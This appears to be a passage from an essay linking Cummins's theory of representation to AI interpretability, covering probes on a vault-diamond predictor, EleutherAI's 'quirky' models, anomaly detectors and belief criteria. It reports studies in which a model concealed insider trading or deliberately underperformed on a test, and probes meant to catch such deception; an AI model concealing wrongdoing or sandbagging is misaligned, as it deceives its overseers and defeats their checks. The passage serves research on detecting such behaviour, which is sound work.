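On Cummins's view, the target depends on what the rest of the system treats the state as representing, so a researcher could look for it by changing the state and seeing what follows. If she changes "on the pedestal" to "in the bag" and the predictor then forecasts a lighter load on the pressure plate, it is treating the state as being about the diamond. If only the predicted picture changes, the state is probably about the picture. She can't identify the target by checking what the state usually matches, because the diamond's location and the camera's picture match it equally well in ordinary cases, and in unusual ones she couldn't tell an error from a state with another target. The state's content is a separate question, which in this example depends on how the state's possible values correspond to places in the room.

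### Probes and information that nothing uses

A probe that read the diamond's location from the predictor's activations would be the simplest kind of reporter, but it might succeed by relying on information that the predictor does not use to make its predictions.

Beckmann and Queloz give a reason to expect that this won't happen often. They argue that a language model learns to distinguish two kinds of input only if doing so helps it predict the next word. If telling the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge never improved its predictions, the model would never learn to do it. This may be true of what a network learns, but a network also carries information that it didn't have to learn. A flexible probe could detect this information, just as flexible alignment maps succeeded with untrained networks.

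EleutherAI, a research group, built a test that separates having information from using it. In 2023 its researchers trained language models to answer questions accurately when the prompt began with the name "Alice", and by a fixed but unreliable method when it began with "Bob". They trained probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. On a standard measure of telling true answers from false ones, the best probe closed 89 per cent of the gap between the models' performance as Alice and as Bob. So the activations still contained the right answer when a model was giving Bob's wrong one.

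In those cases, information about the right answer doesn't affect the models' output, so the second of the signs of knowledge from Christiano and colleagues is missing. Yet the same information does affect their answers to Alice's questions. Cummins's notion of unexploited content fits this well, since it lets us say that a state represents the answer even when the model isn't using it. Unused content can also matter for safety. A probe that detects tampering protects the diamond just as well if the predictor never uses the information the probe finds. Later training might also lead the predictor to use that information, as the rat learned to use its map.

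EleutherAI also used these models to test whether one can detect abnormal reasons. A detector learns from Alice's questions alone and then has to flag Bob's. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reported in 2025 that such detectors worked very well on some tasks. The *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reported very good results on many tasks but not all, and methods that tried to use the network's mechanism didn't consistently beat simpler ones that used only activations. This counts somewhat against the idea that one needs the explanation of an output to tell whether it is abnormal. The test may also be too easy, since a detector could respond to the different names in the prompts without picking up anything about how the model reached its answer.

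*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) applied probes to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in settings where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of ordinary conversations caused a false alarm, the probe caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this too weak to be a robust defence. The result shows that something in the activations correlates with deceptive behaviour, but not that the model represents its answers as false, because a state that represented wrongdoing or role-playing could produce similar scores.

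### Criteria for representation and belief

Beckmann and Queloz explain that researchers at Anthropic used three tests to support the claim that their model Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature was sensitive to the bridge, becoming active for pictures of it and for descriptions in different languages. It was specific, reaching its highest values for this bridge and not for similar bridges or other landmarks. It also affected the model's answers. When the researchers amplified it and asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's, the model named the bridge.

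Specificity is useful because it excludes rival contents such as "bridge" and "famous landmark". But it also leaves few cases in which the feature could misrepresent something. If the feature becomes strongly active for a bridge in Lisbon, it could be misrepresenting that bridge, or it could stand for red suspension bridges. A test that always counts such activity as evidence against the label can never find a misrepresentation. Cummins made this objection to theories that define content by use.

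Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) makes the possibility of error part of the definition of representation. A pattern of activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information in its task, and if the pattern could misrepresent the property. A researcher can test the last condition by altering the activations until a probe reads the wrong value, then checking whether the network behaves as if that value were right. This definition excludes information that the network doesn't use, and applying it gives a researcher some evidence about the target. But it can't distinguish between two properties that occur together in every test. In the vault, "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "the camera will show a diamond" might both meet the definition.

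In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein ask for more because they are interested in belief. The state should be accurate on subjects where one would expect the model to be right, and it should be coherent, so a model that is 90 per cent sure of a statement shouldn't be 50 per cent sure of its opposite. It should also encode truth uniformly, in the same way for geography as for arithmetic, and the model should use it. Coherence and uniformity bring belief closer to Cummins's view that a system is cognitive when its states are reasonable given one another, and a calculator's display wouldn't qualify.

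A state that represents what people would say could also meet these standards. A system that predicts videos of people needs some model of how they think, so it may well contain and use a state that represents what an observer would conclude. If the observer is sensible, that state will be accurate on ordinary subjects, and roughly coherent and uniform. We have even more reason to expect such a state in language models, because they learn from what people have written.

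In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers wants researchers to identify attitudes as well as contents. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or thinking it fairly likely. His central challenge, thought logging, is to build a system that records all of a model's relevant attitudes as they change. An entry would show whether the predictor believes that the diamond is in the bag or is only considering the possibility. Thought logging would supply the attitudes that Cummins's 1989 account leaves out, but it is mainly a goal, and researchers still need a theory of content to fill in the entries. A log built by looking for one state per belief would also miss cases like Cummins's chess program, where the grid and the variable each supply half of what is believed.

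Use and misrepresentation are therefore the conditions that do the most to answer Cummins's difficulties, but none of the proposals establishes a unique content. Researchers can make progress by choosing cases in which the rival interpretations give different answers. For the vault, they could stage thefts that fool everyone watching the video, and keep only the reporters that aren't fooled. This test would count against the human simulator, but it would cover only tricks that the researchers know how to play, and the search program might find one that nobody has thought of.
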